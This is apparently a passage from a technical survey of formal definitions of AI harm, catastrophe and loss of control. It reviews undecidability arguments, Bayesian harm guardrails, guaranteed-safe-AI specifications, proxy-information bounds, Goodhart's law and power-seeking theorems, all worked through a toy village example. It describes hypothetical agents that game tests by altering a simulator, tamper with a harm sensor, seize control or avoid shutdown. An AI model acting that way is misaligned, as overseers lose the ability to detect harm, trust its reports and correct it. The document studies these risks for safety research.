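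To apply this result about all programs to a superintelligent machine, the paper assumes that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, that its inputs include everything such a program could receive, and that its language contains HarmHumans(). The paper concludes that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the machine will do harm.

### The same proof with "hello" in place of harm

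The proof relies only on HarmHumans() finishing and on T being unable to do the same thing first. Suppose HaltHarm printed "hello" instead of calling HarmHumans(), and hid anything T tried to print. It would then print "hello" exactly when T stops, so no program can decide in every case whether another program prints "hello". The argument would also work for a function that cured people, so we can't learn from it what harm is or how hard it is to define.

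Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem (1953), which they summarise as the claim that any non-trivial property of a program is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and their example is "harm humans". The summary is a little too broad, because Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, and some properties of its text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, are decidable.

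Whether a program harms people also depends on what its outputs do in the world. A program that prints the number 3 is harmless if the number appears on a screen and deadly if the number opens a valve that floods a village. Rice's theorem can apply only after someone specifies, in an interpretation map, which outputs harm people in which circumstances. The theorem doesn't supply this map.

### Checking particular programs

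Soon after the journal version appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response accepts that no procedure can judge every program but points out that engineers only need to judge the ones they build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that an entire operating system correctly implements its design. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

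In the village example, the four fixed policies are easy to check, because the machine clears the village only if its rule for A is "Clear". But suppose the machine's policy is to run one step of some program T each year, wait until T stops, and then clear the village. Deciding whether the machine ever clears the village is then the halting problem for T. Checking whether it does so within 100 years is still easy, because we only have to run T for 100 steps.

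Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers could stick to programs they can check. They reply that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligent machine couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change without powerful sensors, a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input.

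Studying one particular program isn't enough if that program will run whatever it finds in its input, because its behaviour is then as hard to predict as that of all programs together. CSER replies that designers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that it doesn't need to do so to solve the problems people care about. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for what they choose to do.

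The proof would also fail under a milder restriction, in which an AI can write and run its own code but both the AI and each run have a time limit. A checker could then in principle simulate the AI on every possible input. This would be hopelessly slow for any interesting system, but the obstacle would be computing time rather than Turing's theorem. The claim that restricted programs are useless is therefore too strong in principle, although current verification methods may still be too weak.

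The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know". A checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is harmless will reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case we would have to accept a small but positive error rate, but those errors could all be rejections of harmless programs.

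A cautious checker still needs a definition of harm. In CSER's version of the proof, the harmful act is a call to a function named unsafe_function(), a label written by hand, much like the forbidden zone in Pong. A checker could search for calls to that function, but a real program could poison a reservoir by sending an ordinary, unlabelled instruction to a pump.

### A bound on the probability of harm

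Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, represent harm as a variable H that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. They ask how likely an action is to cause harm when the machine has several theories of the world and doesn't know which is true. They compare the theories to members of a committee, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of risk is always at least as high as that member's.

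Some theories are too implausible to be worth considering, so the method keeps only part of the committee. The machine lists its theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of all the theories down to and including that one. The main result is then

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory that the machine keeps

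With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every moment and for every action, provided that α is smaller than δ × w. Here w is the probability that the machine gave to the true theory before seeing any data. The result depends on several conditions:

- The true theory is in the machine's collection, and w is greater than 0.
- The collection is finite or can be written as an infinite list.
- Every theory gives a probability for H as well as for the observations.
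- The machine can calculate the theories' probabilities exactly.

This method takes the highest chance of harm from a set of models, and a "guardrail" blocks any action for which that chance exceeds a chosen limit. Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent used the lowest expected reward from a similar set.

Suppose the machine in the village is considering the gamble and "harm" means falling into B, which in fact has a chance of 10%. The machine has three theories:

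| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm | Kept if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 1% | 1 |
| True | 25% | 10% | 0.26 |
| Grim | 5% | 60% | 0.05 |

The probability-weighted average of the three estimates is 6.2%, which understates the real risk. With α at 0.1, the machine drops the grim theory and gets the right answer, 10%. But if the true theory also had a probability of 25% at the start and the designers want the bound to hold with 95% probability, α has to be below 0.0125. The machine must then keep the grim theory, and the bound is 60%, six times the true risk. Because the designers don't know which theory is true, they also can't calculate w and have to assume a minimum for it.

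Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound for data drawn independently from one fixed source. After enough draws, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted chance of harm never understates the risk. The theorem doesn't specify how many draws are enough, and it doesn't apply to a machine whose actions affect the data it receives next, because those data aren't independent.

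The method was tested on a slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 theories about how well each arm pays. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded, killing the agent and ending the game, so seeking high payouts directly conflicted with staying safe. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, this lenient guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

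### Where the harm variable comes from

An explosion is easy to recognise because the experimenters defined it as a payout above a certain number. For more general harms, Bengio and colleagues say that some process has to produce information about harm, though developers don't have to write down a safety constraint. They leave building that process to future work. Data alone can't provide this information for extinction, because no record that people could use contains an example. Their framework also allows a separate function to give the probability that any predicted state is harmful, perhaps using a language model with some information about human preferences. For extinction, nearly all the information about harm would have to come from such a function.

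The theories can also include uncertainty about what "harm" means. For example, the village designers disagree about C, the state of permanent dependence, and the machine could have one theory in which C is harmless and another in which it is harmful. Both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If α is small enough, the machine keeps both and treats seizing control as certain to cause harm.

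This settles the designers' dispute in favour of caution without deciding who is right. But if one designer thought that any permanent change was harmful, the same rule would also block the cure that permanently improves life in the village. Bengio and his co-authors list overcaution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

Harm may also occur without anyone recording it. Suppose a sensor counts the villagers, and the machine rewires it to report 100 people and then clears the village. In one theory, H is 1 when harm occurs, and in another, H is 1 when the sensor records harm. While the sensor works, the theories make the same predictions, so their relative probabilities stay the same. After the rewiring, the data favour the theory about recorded harm, in which nothing bad has happened. But if α is small enough, the machine will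 still be considering both theories just before it would first tamper with the sensor. It can then avoid tampering at all, if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

### Safety specifications over a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI should have to show that it meets a written standard, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Their proposal has three parts:

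- The world model describes what may happen after each action. It can give a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one, for cases in which nobody knows the right number.
- The safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model, such as the probability that nobody dies.
- The verifier calculates or estimates that number, ideally with a proof that others can check.

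The system counts as safe if the number falls in a permitted range. In the village, the world model is the list of states and transition probabilities. The table gives the probability that each policy will break each of three possible specifications within ten years of the first choice.

| Choice in A | The village is never empty | There are never fewer than 50 people | Somebody can always use the off switch |
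|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gamble | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Seize | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clear | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A verifier can fill in every cell, but that doesn't determine which column is the right definition of safety. If the chance that a gamble fails is known only to lie between 5% and 20%, the 65% becomes a range from 40% to 89%, and a cautious verifier would use the upper figure. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof of perfect safety over n steps supports confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1%, that is about 90% after 100 steps.

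The paper includes eight example applications. Four of them show how the specifications change as they come closer to people:

| Application | What the specification requires |
|---|---|
| Translating code into another language | the new program does the same as the old one and has none of the listed security flaws |
| Self-driving cars | the car obeys a ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller set for its backup system |
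| DNA synthesis | the machine rejects sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxic substances |
| Household robots | the robot does its chores and ensures that no harm comes to humans |

A programmer can define a security flaw in terms of code, but the specification "no harm comes to humans" uses the word "harm" without defining it.

### Specifying harm to people

Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a "vague predicate" because people disagree about whether someone has been harmed in borderline cases. They also warn that any easier measure substituted for it would be subject to Goodhart's law. They rank ways of writing specifications from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that covers everything humans might want in every context. At level 4, the specification is written in formal logic, but neural networks link human concepts to physical states. A verifier could then prove that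 a policy protects whatever the networks classify as a person, which helps only if those classifications are correct. Defining a person in physical terms is also a hard problem.

An appendix defines harm more precisely, using a causal model, which describes how some variables determine others and what would change if somebody intervened. The modeller gives every outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and chooses a default utility, which is the level that would be normal in the circumstances. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

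In the village example, a state's true reward can serve as its utility, with the default set at 0.8, the value of A. Clearing the village causes harm because D is worth 0 and waiting would have kept the village in A. A gamble causes harm if the village falls into B but not if the gamble succeeds, whereas the oracle that marks whole transcripts might mark the decision as harmful in both cases. Seizing control causes harm whether C is worth 0.7 or 0.1, but with a default of 0.6 it causes harm only if C is worth 0.1. The definition therefore gives a clear yes-or-no answer only after the modeller has supplied the utilities and the default. The paper describes the definition as a starting point and says it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

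Critics doubt that the necessary world models are possible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the proposals require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown and that the proofs would also require quantum chemistry. This objection is strongest for specifications such as the one for DNA synthesis, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the bodies it enters. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that physics alone can't settle such questions.

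Their general answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, an adequate model of the relevant parts of the world should be possible. Even if that is true, the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can check. An accurate model also wouldn't specify which outcomes count as harm. They suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them conflict, but people would still have to decide those cases.

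Work on verifiable world models was still at an early stage in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents them as a vision, although it cites experiments in which researchers could measure how much a simplified model left out. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a world model can predict accurately and still be unsafe, because an error in its memory or in how it evaluates outcomes can lead to a dangerous decision.

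Dalrymple was able to develop the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), as head of the programme described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One part of the programme was meant to produce a general-purpose workflow for building AI with such guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team for this part because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. It put more effort into an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says will let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. The agency has since moved the programme's applications towards cybersecurity, where a specification can refer to programs and permissions without having to define harm to a person.

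## Catastrophe as true value below a baseline

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as things going far worse with an AI than they would have gone without one. Someone who can't write a test for harm may still be able to say how well things would go without the AI. The paper places a cut-off on the true reward and proves that, under certain conditions, designers would have to convey a great deal of information to keep a very capable agent above it.

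### The designers, the agent and the environment

The model has policies and outcomes but no states, and each outcome is an entire future. The environment is a table that gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1.

The designers fix the proxy first. The agent then learns the environment and picks the policy that scores highest on the proxy. Nobody knows the environment or the full true reward in advance, so both are random variables in the model. The agent's performance is its true reward averaged over both.

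Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Marklund and his co-authors call such objectives consequentialist. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a model to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but they leave the agent free to use methods nobody has considered.

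### Contemporary and primordial value

The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward that a policy can earn if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The authors' example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. They call this value contemporary because they think of it as how things stand before anyone deploys an AI.

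The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward that results when an agent knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designers want. Suppose a superintelligent robot does everything it can to get camera images that an untrained network scores highly. The robot might rearrange the world until the world looked nothing like it does now. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

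The safety threshold, V†, can be any number from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the unrelated goal. Performance below it counts as catastrophic. An agent that tried to minimise the true reward could do worse than the primordial value, but the theory is about agents indifferent to what people want.

In the example of a coding agent maintaining an energy grid's software, the contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it today. An agent that did nothing would leave that value unchanged, and one that acted at random would be unlikely to write a change that anyone accepted. A competent agent that the company rewards for preventing outages might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading passes a safety limit. It might then loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that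 the code still passes its periodic tests. The proxy would improve, but a catastrophic blackout would become more likely.

The company could forbid changes to the simulator once it had thought of this failure. But Marklund and his co-authors argue, much as Cohen and Hutter do, that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### The number of bits in a safe proxy

Their first theorem sets a lower limit on how much information the designers must convey. This amount is the mutual information I(r*; r̂), the number of bits that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the designers send the agent a fixed-length message, such as a set of rules or a record of people's choices between pairs of outcomes, the message must be at least I(r*; r̂) bits long.

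The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's average true reward is at least V†.
- The true reward is independent of what the agent is able to bring about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.

It then follows that

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [V† × log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) × log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

Here q is V̄ + σ̄/2, which may be called the primordial term. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could produce it if it tried, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. The designers must therefore convey more if arbitrary goals rarely lead to good outcomes, and still more if they can't tell which outcomes the agent will be able to produce.

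A special case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. One outcome in a thousand is safe, and one in a million is attainable. A capable agent with an unrelated goal ends up in an arbitrary attainable outcome, so the primordial value is 0.001. A policy picked at random has a 60% chance of leading to a safe outcome, so the contemporary value is 0.6. The threshold is 0.5.

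The proof sorts the outcomes at random into a million groups, of which only one is attainable. The agent knows which group this is, but the designers don't when they write the proxy. The agent then chooses the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. To reach the threshold, the top-ranked outcome must be safe in half of the million groups on average. A random pick is safe one time in a thousand, and raising this to one in two takes about 4 bits of information per group. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

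If the designers had known which group was attainable, they would have needed only 4 bits. The factor of a million comes from having to write one proxy that covers every environment the agent might encounter. Marklund and his co-authors compare this proxy to a contingency plan that must list a safe alternative for each case in which the earlier choices turn out to be impossible.

### Half a megabyte or a million terabytes

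Half a megabyte is about the size of a small photograph, but that much information is harder to convey through people's choices between pairs of options. If the pairs are picked without using any knowledge of the designers' preferences, each answer supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least four million answers. This is expensive but possible. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

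| Threshold | Primordial term | Highest attainability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a thousand | 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a million | 4 million bits, or half a megabyte |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | one in a million | 0.5 million bits, or 66 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | one in a billion | one in a million | 14 million bits, or 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | one in a billion | 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte |

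Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts. They think specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes, which would be prohibitive. But they offer these figures only as rough guesses, and nobody has measured the primordial term or the attainability of outcomes for a coding agent or any other real system.

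The part of the formula in square brackets depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If half of all outcomes were safe, identifying a safe one would take about one bit, even if each outcome were a terabyte long. For the bracket to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the primordial term would have to be a decimal with about 4.8 trillion zeros before its first nonzero digit. A number that small isn't absurd if any terabyte of data counts as a possible outcome, because nearly all such outcomes would be random noise. However, a designer could exclude the noise with one short rule.

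The bound can also become large when every outcome is hard to attain. If the bracket stays at 4 bits, the bound reaches a million terabytes when the most attainable outcome has a chance of about one in two billion billion. This condition is easily met, since any outcome that includes a record of 61 fair coin flips has a smaller chance than that because the agent can't control how the coins land. But outcomes that differ only in their coin flips are equally good by any ordinary standard, and the designers could cover all of them with one instruction.

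### Outcomes that resemble one another

Both of these shortcuts violate the third condition of the theorem. If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, an agent that learns that one history of the grid is good learns nothing about another history that differs by a single character. No general rule can work in such a world, so a safe proxy, unsurprisingly, has to be long.

Marklund and his co-authors acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem relaxes the condition by dividing the outcomes into known cells. The reward is the same throughout a cell and independent between cells, so an agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all beyond it. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

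They argue that this may not help much. If the environment is deterministic, each outcome is either possible or impossible, and similar outcomes might be all possible or all impossible. A cell would then be exactly as attainable as any one of its members, and the bound would be just as large.

The argument depends heavily on similar outcomes being possible or impossible together, since an agent only has to reach one outcome in a cell. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The probability that at least one is possible is then 63%, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6.

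A single cell can also make the bound very small, because the formula uses the highest attainability. A capable agent could almost certainly reach the cell "the grid runs much as it does today", since people already reach it. With p close to 1, the theorem requires only about 4 bits. The theorem then can't establish that a safe proxy for the grid would be long, although it doesn't prove that one would be short, because it gives only a lower limit. People also know in advance that this cell is good and attainable, which the other assumptions about rewards rule out.

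### Ignorant machines in the village

The theory also assumes that a machine with no knowledge is fairly harmless. That is plausible if causing harm takes many correct steps. For example, random typing almost never produces working code, let alone code that could shut down a country's power grid.

In the village, every action takes a single step. If the machine picks one of its four actions at random each year, it has a 50% chance of seizing control or clearing the village in any year that the village is in A. After five years of random choices, the village is in C or D with a probability of about 95%. The true value of this random policy is 4.3 if C is worth 0.7 and 1.9 if C is worth 0.1, compared with 8 for waiting.

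A machine that can't tell its actions apart does best by picking one blindly and repeating it, because this gives it a one-in-four chance of always waiting. The contemporary value is the average over the four actions, 5.8 or 4.5 depending on C.

Now suppose the machine knows exactly what its actions do, but its goal is to keep the village in one of the four states, chosen at random. It waits if the chosen state is A, gambles if it is B, seizes control if it is C and clears the village if it is D. Each action has a one in four chance, so the primordial value is also 5.8 or 4.5. Because the two baselines are equal, no safety threshold fits between them.

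If seizing control and clearing the village each required a 20-digit code, an ignorant machine would almost never find either one. The highest value it could achieve would rise to about 7.6, while the primordial value would stay the same. Whether ignorance is safe therefore depends on what the machine's controls are connected to and how many correct steps a disaster takes.

### A verdict on average performance

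The designers could still set a cut-off of their own. Suppose they choose 4, half the value of waiting.

| Choice in A | True value if C is worth 0.7 | True value if C is worth 0.1 | Below 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 8 | no |
| Gamble | 7.3 | 7.3 | no |
| Seize | 7.1 | 1.7 | only if C is worth 0.1 |
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |

Whether C counts as catastrophic depends on its true reward, as it does when philosophers define existential catastrophe by lost value. It also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 7.2, seizing control would be catastrophic for both groups of designers and gambling would not, even though only gambling can kill anyone.

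The definition doesn't single out extinction, because it is based on a policy's average result. A machine that tosses a fair coin in the first year, then either waits forever or clears the village, has a value of 4.4, the average of 8 and 0.8. That is above the cut-off, so its performance isn't catastrophic under this definition, even though the machine has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

Marklund and colleagues also average over the possible true rewards. If the designers' two views of C are equally likely to be correct, seizing control is worth the average of 7.1 and 1.7, which is also 4.4. Certain and permanent dependence then gets the same score as an even chance of extinction. Neither counts as a catastrophe, though both would if the cut-off were 4.5.

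### Limited optimisation

The paper's third theorem is more hopeful. It is called Goldilocks' law because it concerns agents that are capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The number λ (lambda) represents optimisation pressure. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and incurs a penalty for departing from it. At λ = 0 it picks among these policies at random, and as λ grows it gives more weight to those that score well on the proxy.

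Marklund and his co-authors prove that, however few bits the designers can convey, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above 0 for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The result assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value. The proof builds the proxy by adding random noise to a small multiple of the true reward. This proxy gives little information about any one outcome, but on average it is higher for better outcomes, so a small amount of optimization pressure increases the true value.

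The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and output in the village isn't one. The best uninformed policies in the village are the four that repeat a single action, and at λ = 0 their average true value is 5.8 if C is worth 0.7. The agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of λ times the policy's value by output. At λ = 0.1, the machine clears the village with a probability of 58%, and the average true value falls to 3.6. Even the slightest increase in λ above 0 lowers the average true value, because output tends to be high where the true value is low.

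Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early and by penalising departures from a base model, but both methods also limit how useful the system can be. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, so that designers can respond to situations as they arise instead of planning for every one in advance. They leave open how far their results apply to current systems, which usually stop learning before deployment and may not be maximising any reward afterwards.

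### Conditions under which a proxy harms the true goal

The bound on bits applies to proxies that contain too little information, whatever they reward. Other researchers have asked which particular proxies become harmful when an agent pursues them without limit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which researchers test how closely an agent's values match human values and deploy the agent if it passes. The agent then shifts probability towards the states it values most. The paper calls the agent's values η-catastrophic if the average human value ends up at or below a number η (eta) as the agent's power grows, whatever the starting point and the optimisation method. Like the safety threshold, η is a cutoff, but it isn't tied to any baseline.

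In the simplest case, the world has finitely many states with values from 0 to 1, and the test allows the agent to disagree with people about the values of a certain fraction of them. If people regard no state as perfect, the worst possible agent can pass whenever the test allows at least one disagreement. For example, suppose a railway junction has two switches and four settings. The agent agrees with people about three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and one such error would still be enough for the agent to choose a crash.

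The test can be looser if people regard many states as perfect, because the agent must also undervalue all of those before a disaster can be the single state it values most. If 100 states out of 1,000 are perfect and people assign at least three different values, a test that allows disagreement about 10% of the states excludes the worst case. In a continuous world, no test based on how often the agent's values differ from human values is strict enough, because the agent's values can match human values almost everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst state. A guarantee that the two never differ by more than 0.1 would prevent this, but researchers can't establish that by sampling states.

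Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such values exist, and that training may be unlikely to produce anything as contrived as the spike. Marklund and colleagues make a broader claim, about the average performance of any proxy with too few bits, but they need stronger assumptions about how true rewards are distributed.

A proxy can also fail because it omits something the designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a content recommendation system that affects four things its designer values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, true utility starts at 16. As the system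 raises revenue and engagement together, true utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays above that level. Like Marklund and his co-authors, they recommend revising the proxy while the system is running.

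A proxy that includes every attribute can still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues consider a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction but weighs them differently from its owners. It may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice all satisfaction. If the attributes have limits, some proxy of this kind is η-catastrophic exactly when people assign a value of η or less to some efficient combination, one where no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

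A statistical approach avoids describing the world at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. They represent optimisation by looking only at cases in which the proxy exceeds some level, and then raising that level. They distinguish four results:

| Type of Goodhart's law | What happens as the level rises |
|---|---|
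| None | the goal approaches its maximum and stays correlated with the proxy |
| Benign | the goal approaches its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy falls to zero |
| Weak | the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | the goal falls to its minimum |

Optimisation remains useful whenever extreme values are more common for the goal than for the discrepancy, according to the summary of earlier results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). This is the case if both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy is independent of it with a variance of 1, the goal makes up about 80% of a very high proxy score.

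In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal is rarely extreme, the discrepancy between proxy and goal often is, and large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is small. A very high proxy score then comes almost entirely from the discrepancy. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the average goal to a quarter. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that designers usually can't observe the goal or the discrepancy, so they may not know which case applies to them.

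The same procedure works in the village if each state starts out equally likely and output is the proxy.

| Output required | States that remain | Average true reward if C is worth 0.7 | Average true reward if C is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | A, B, C, D | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| at least 1 | A, C, D | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| at least 2 | C, D | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| at least 3 | D | 0 | 0 |

This is the strong case because the true reward ends at its minimum. But for designers who value C at 0.7, the first increase in required output raises the average true reward, because it removes only the disaster state.

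## Loss of control as the loss of human power over outcomes

Designers who rely on the true reward can't agree about C, the state in which the villagers are well fed but can't change anything. Measures of human power avoid that dispute because they depend on whether people's choices still decide what happens, not on how good the results are. Under these measures, "loss of control" means that people's choices no longer decide what happens, whether or not people can still stop the machine.

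In the village, the relevant choice is the yearly vote on whether to build a well or a school. The vote takes effect only in states A and B. Each year's outcome has to include what people build, because the four states don't record it.

### Empowerment and POWER

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give its one-step form as

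E = max I(a; s′)

Here a is a person's action, s′ is the state that follows, and I(a; s′) is their mutual information, the number of bits that the outcome reveals about the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, including random ones.

In A and B, anyone who sees what the villagers built can tell how they voted, so empowerment is 1 bit. If the builders misheard the vote one time in ten, empowerment would fall to 0.53 bits. In C, the outcome is independent of the vote, so empowerment is 0. In D, nobody can act, so there are no actions to maximise over. Empowerment is therefore undefined, and a modeller has to stipulate a value. Setting it to zero, the obvious choice, gives the empty village the same score as C.

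One-step empowerment also takes no account of later years. A scores 1 bit even if the machine is about to clear the village.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure that does look ahead. They call it POWER, and it is the average of the best value attainable over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

A goal is a reward function R that gives each state a score, and V*(s) is the highest discounted return that any policy earns from s under that goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single year's reward.

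If every score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent with no choices has a POWER of ½, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws. With three states, its POWER is ¾.

Now suppose each goal assigns a score to each combination of a state and a building project. If the machine waits, the villagers have a POWER of ⅔ in A and B, because they can pick the better of two projects every year. In C and D, their POWER is ½. Dead villagers still have a POWER of ½ because a random goal gives an empty village an average score of ½.

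### Turner's conjecture and his theorems

Turner and his co-authors developed POWER to study what AI systems would do, so the agent in their theorems is the AI. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of functions made by assigning its scores to the states in different orders. The theorems give conditions under which "most" reward functions favour power-seeking, meaning at least half of every orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens this result. In its toy example, the agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which represents shutdown. If the agent cares about average reward, at least three-quarters of every orbit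 favours avoiding shutdown.

The same count works for the village. Leaving out the gamble, the machine can stay forever in A, C or D. If we assign three different scores to these states in every possible way, C or D gets the highest score in two-thirds of the cases, and in those cases the villagers lose control. But the fraction depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. Splitting C into ten versions raises it to eleven-twelfths, while splitting A into ten instead lowers it to one-sixth.

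Turner linked power-seeking to disaster in an essay called *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. The conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A catastrophe in this sense destroys people's ability to get what they want. The argument has two steps:

- As long as people control the future, they can still get much of what they want, so there has been no catastrophe.
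- Realistically, an agent takes control from people only to gain power for its own goal.

Turner allows for exceptions. Some unaligned goals are best served by doing nothing, a malicious AI might harm people as an end in itself, and an AI that mismanaged a power grid could trigger a nuclear war. The essay also considers only a single AI. One commenter objected that this definition of catastrophe is really about control and would include a takeover by a friendly AI. Turner replied that an agent that helps people get what they want doesn't destroy their ability to get it.

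The theorems support only part of this argument. They show that an optimal agent often keeps its own options open and avoids shutdown, but not that it gains those options at people's expense. They are also far from showing that AI could disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically, which is the worry Thorstad describes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Turner and Tadepalli extend the results beyond optimal agents because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

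In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that power-seeking is optimal for most goals under certain conditions. He separately predicts that most goals would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he said he thought such an AI would choose a non-catastrophic outcome for very few of the objectives it might maximise. These predictions are informed opinions that don't follow from the theorems.

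The village example also includes a catastrophe that doesn't come from seeking POWER. With random scores again, the machine's POWER is at least ¾ in A, where it can choose where to stay, and ½ in C and D, where it has no choices left. Clearing the village therefore reduces the machine's POWER, even though it maximises output. A real machine that had taken over would presumably have plenty of choices, but the example doesn't include them.

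### An AI that maximises human power

Heitzig and Potham propose using human power as an AI's objective. They measure one person's power by

W = log₂ X, where X is the sum of V(s, g)² over all possible goals g

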